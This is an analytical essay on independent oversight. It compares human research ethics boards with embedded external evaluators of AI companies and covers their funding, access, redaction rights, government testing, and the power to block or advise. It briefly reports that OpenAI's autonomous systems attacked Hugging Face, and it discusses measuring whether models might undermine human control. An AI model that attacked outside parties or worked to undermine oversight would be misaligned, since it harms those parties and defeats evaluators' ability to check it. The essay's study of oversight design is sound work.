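A review body could run the software first and give people its report along with the application. People could instead read the application first and record their view before they see the software's report. Or the software could approve everything it doesn't flag, while people read the flagged applications and a random 5% of the rest. The table assumes that people act on every correct flag. If they defer to the software, they miss 60% of the flaws it overlooked, rather than 20%.

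| Arrangement | Applications people read | Flaws that get through if mistakes are independent | Flaws that get through if people miss everything the software misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Software first, people stay alert | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Software first, people defer | 1,000 | 3 | 5 |
| People first, software second | 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Software approves routine cases | 228 | 5 | 5 |

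Running the software first may save time, but reviewers who focus on the problems it lists can easily miss others. Hosseini and colleagues think software could help after reviewers have finished, by pointing out issues they overlooked or decisions that are inconsistent with earlier ones. This protects the reviewers' independence but doesn't reduce the amount they have to read.

Reading first also creates a problem with false alarms. The software catches 45 flaws, but people have already found 36 of them, so it adds only nine. It also flags about 142 sound applications, so only about 6% of its new warnings are right, and reviewers may start to dismiss them without much thought. If they dismissed half of the nine correct warnings, five or six flaws would get through instead of one.

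Letting the software approve routine cases saves more than three-quarters of the reading, but nobody looks at most of the flaws it misses, and the random re-check would find very few of them. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how many of those flaws people would catch (see the last two columns of the table). If people would catch most of them, software approval would let about four more flaws through, but if they would miss the same ones, the extra reading achieves nothing. A board can test this by planting flaws in some applications and having people and software read them separately.

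Software has one advantage over a committee when someone discovers a new kind of flaw. A board can't reread its last 1,000 applications, but it can add the flaw to the software's instructions, have the software check all 1,000 overnight, and have people review the ones the software flags.

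## Does it matter who pays the reviewer and who can overrule it?

Whether a person or a program finds a flaw, somebody still has to object to it, and objecting can be expensive. Suppose a board charges $4,000 per review, and one drug company sends it 100 studies a year. If the board rejects one of them, there is a 10% chance that the company takes all its business elsewhere, so the rejection costs the board $40,000 on average. Approving a dangerous study could ruin the board, at a cost of $20 million, but only if someone traces the harm back to the review. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, approval costs $20,000 on average, half as much as rejection. (All these figures are guesses.)

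This board could become careless without anyone on it being dishonest. A manager who notices that clients leave after hard questions may hire reviewers who ask fewer. But the financial incentive reverses if carelessness is easier to detect. With a one in 200 chance of getting caught, approving the dangerous study would cost the board $100,000 on average. Coast IRB closed soon after the undercover test exposed it, so clients sometimes punish a board that gets caught.

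Reviewers who charge no fees can face similar pressure. A university board works for an institution that wants research grants, and a government evaluator may answer to officials who want a model released. More cases mean more income for a board that charges fees, but mostly more pressure to hurry for volunteers and salaried staff.

### The growth of boards that charge fees

Independent boards make up only 2% of American boards. But GAO found that their share of research on investigational drugs (drugs that companies are still testing) rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, when they overtook university boards. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the independent boards' share, or about 44% of all this research. Both companies grew by buying or merging with other boards.

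The figures may exaggerate the growth. FDA officials told GAO that pandemic restrictions on hospitals and universities may have reduced the number of trials their boards reviewed in 2020 and 2021. Investigators also supply the data voluntarily, and the number of drug applications in the records fell from 3,623 in 2012 to 1,582 in 2021.

GAO linked 28% of the applications to independent boards in 2012 and 53% in 2021, which works out to about 1,010 and 840 applications. By this count, independent boards' work shrank a little while other boards' work fell by more than two-thirds. If university researchers just became less likely to send in the form, part of the rising share is an artifact. (One application can cover many studies, so these numbers don't show how much each kind of board reviewed.)

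GAO attributes the growth of independent boards partly to drug companies, which began paying for more trials and wanted quick answers. Federal rules also helped. Since 1981 the FDA has required review of trials in places such as private doctors' offices, which have no board of their own. The government later encouraged studies with several sites to use a single board, then required it for many of them. It also clarified that a hospital relying on an outside board would not be liable for that board's violations of the Common Rule. Once independent boards were profitable, private equity firms bought and merged them.

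### Whether fees make reviews worse

Fees have advantages. A board can use them to hire more reviewers when applications increase, which is difficult for a board of volunteers. Four independent boards told GAO that they first reviewed a study about a week after receiving it, compared with three to eight weeks at three boards attached to institutions. One expert said that boards backed by private equity had well-trained staff and that people trusted their reviews. Two boards without such backing said that the private equity-backed boards had also trained staff elsewhere.

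On the other side, three experts told GAO that for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. This is an opinion about incentives, but others have repeated such opinions from GAO's interviews as if they were GAO's own. *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes Warren as saying the GAO report found that private equity creates panels "beholden to their clients". *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, a brief from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, attributes to GAO the concern that these boards may focus less on potential harms.

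There is better evidence of conflicts of interest at universities. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions. Of those who reported a conflict, 20% didn't always disclose it to the board, down from 45% in a similar survey ten years earlier. Of the same group, 25% had voted on a protocol in which they had a conflict, which federal rules forbid. The survey covered only academic boards, so it can't show whether independent ones are better.

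Federal rules don't require boards to manage organizational conflicts of interest, where the hospital or company that runs the board would gain from an approval. Ten of the 11 boards in GAO's sample had procedures for this anyway. Five independent boards barred people who work on the business side from becoming members, and four institutional boards barred people who raise research funds. These rules are sensible, but some experts told GAO there was no evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions.

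The claim that fees make reviews worse is plausible, but it rests on an argument about incentives. GAO's undercover test doesn't settle it, because the investigators never sent their fictitious device to a university board. Researchers could compare commercial and university boards by planting flaws in applications to both. If one kind missed 10% of the flaws and the other missed 20%, researchers would need to send about 200 flawed protocols to each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could split the commercial boards' 200 evenly between WCG and Advarra, which review much of American drug research.

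### Choosing the most lenient board

An applicant who dislikes one board's answer can try another, a practice called board shopping. GAO's undercover test showed how easy this could be, since one board approved a protocol that two others had questioned. It is hard to know how often real applicants do this because each board sees mainly its own files.

One remedy is to make applicants disclose earlier reviews of the same study. The rule would have to cover withdrawn applications and unanswered questions as well as rejections, or applicants could avoid it by withdrawing as soon as a board seemed doubtful. Disclosure still wouldn't affect an applicant who knows which board is the most lenient and goes there first. It could also harm good studies, because a board that learns of an earlier rejection might reject the neonatal trial without considering whether the other committee was right.

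A third party, such as a government office, could instead assign each study to a board. Boards would then have no reason to be lenient to attract applicants. If the office assigned studies at random, each board would get a similar mix, so a board that approved far more than the others would be easy to spot. However, boards would also have less reason to be quick, and companies would have a reason to pressure the office.

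Making all boards nonprofit would remove owners who want a profit, but a nonprofit that lives on fees can still lose a large client. A common fund that collected applicants' fees and paid the boards would help more. Arnold Ventures' proposals include performance standards for boards, more money for federal oversight, and a duty to consider data from similar studies that failed. These could improve reviews, but they would still let applicants choose and pay their reviewers.

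### Who pays AI evaluators and lets them in

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators too, but some evaluators refuse developers' money. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies, and has never taken funding from the companies themselves. It does use large amounts of free tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models). Without these, it would have to raise more money or do less testing.

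Refusing fees also makes it harder for a reviewer to expand. A board that charges for each review can grow with its caseload, but donations don't rise automatically when companies release more models. METR lists 27 technical staff, and it sent a team of six to one company, Anthropic.

The table compares an independent ethics board with three arrangements for AI.

| | Independent ethics board | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | US testing center |
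|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The applicant | Donors; AI companies give free tokens | No payment to Transluce; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Taxpayers |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Usually the applicant | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | The government, if the company agrees to testing |
| What access does it get? | The protocol and the applicant's answers | Described as similar to an employee's | Selected models and records for six weeks | What the company agrees to provide |
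| Can it publish? | Usually keeps reviews private | Yes, but Anthropic can require redactions | Yes, with possible redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Has stopped publishing reports on particular systems |
| Can it stop the project or release? | Yes | No such power announced | No such power in the published terms | No |

The METR arrangement began in October 2026. Anthropic promised METR employee-like access in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and required that evaluators be independent, saying they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it. The METR team works in Anthropic's offices and uses its internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require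 the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

METR's earlier formal terms were stricter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. But in METR's November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

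This doesn't show that METR had become less independent. The November assessment had more to redact because it drew on much more private data than the earlier review, which used only Anthropic's internal risk report. METR also had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But readers can't check METR's reasoning against most of the best evidence, so they have to trust its judgment.

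Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that isn't good enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for evaluators to "verify" or "audit" much. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When experts don't agree on what counts as good evidence, publishing the evidence lets others find mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning.

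Critics also doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if the METR employees who deal with Anthropic had to meet the legal standard of independence for auditors, METR would probably have to step aside altogether. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted.

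The ties are real, but there is only weak evidence that they have softened METR's conclusions. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold, but not about the low risk of catastrophe. Such limited disagreement could come from an evaluator that wanted to keep its access or from an honest one that thought the risk was low.

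### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The promise followed news that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

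Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who only see the finished model also can't check whether the company's monitoring covers all its internal uses. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluation itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because harm can happen inside the company before any release.

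OpenAI gave the assessors less access than Altman had promised. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December, with access to a handful of models and selected records. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report.

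Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager cut a safety test short. If OpenAI won't confirm this and no record of it exists, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions.

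If an OpenAI employee who hasn't been approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

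Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, but the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

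### Government reviewers and the White House

The American testing center doesn't depend on companies for money, but it does depend on politicians. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science and technology director and the national cyber director. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press relied on two anonymous former officials.

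Critics worry that the White House could alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Neither report describes anyone changing a finding, but the center has stopped publishing reports on particular systems, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change. The center's leadership is also unstable. The administration hired a director in April and fired them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months.

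Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. If the standard is badly designed, no outsider has both the authority and the expertise to point this out. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict the work they can do for others, so they don't rely on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

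This would make the assessors independent of the companies but less independent of the government. The proposal counts the centers' existing work with the agencies that run the process as an advantage, but the centers may hesitate to tell an important customer that its standard is wrong. Their assessment would also have to fit into the order's 30 days of access, unless they helped design the tests beforehand. The criticism of the NSA's double role rests on the structure of the process, because the standard is classified and outsiders can't tell whether the director has ever misapplied it.

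### The power to block and the power to advise

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR's finding about the July models also came out in November, too late to affect their release.

Advice can still have consequences. According to NPR, METR's report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research led to concern in the field and calls for new regulation. Companies may also show an adviser things they would hide from someone who could stop a release, although nobody has tested this.

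An evaluator with the power to block a release is harder to ignore, but its decisions also matter more to the company, which then has more reason to lobby the evaluator, threaten it or appeal to its superiors. Suppose evaluators notice 80% of dangerous models. If they can only advise, and companies follow their advice 60% of the time, they stop 48% of these models. If they can block a release but their superiors overrule them half the time, they stop only 40%. In this example, the power to block stops more dangerous models only if superiors overrule fewer than 40% of objections. No one has measured how often AI companies follow evaluators' advice or how often superiors overrule their objections.

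Ethics boards are partly protected from this pressure because hospital officials can't allow a study the board has rejected. But officials can still replace the board's members or cut its budget afterwards. An AI evaluator with the power to block a release would need similar protection, including fixed terms for its leaders and funding that neither the company nor the officials who want the release can quickly withdraw.

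There are options between advice and a veto. An evaluator could be allowed to delay a release by 14 days if it publishes its reasons, and an independent panel could extend the delay. Or the law could require the company to publish the evaluator's objection and its own answer before the release. The company could still go ahead, but anyone investigating a later accident would know what the evaluator had told the company.
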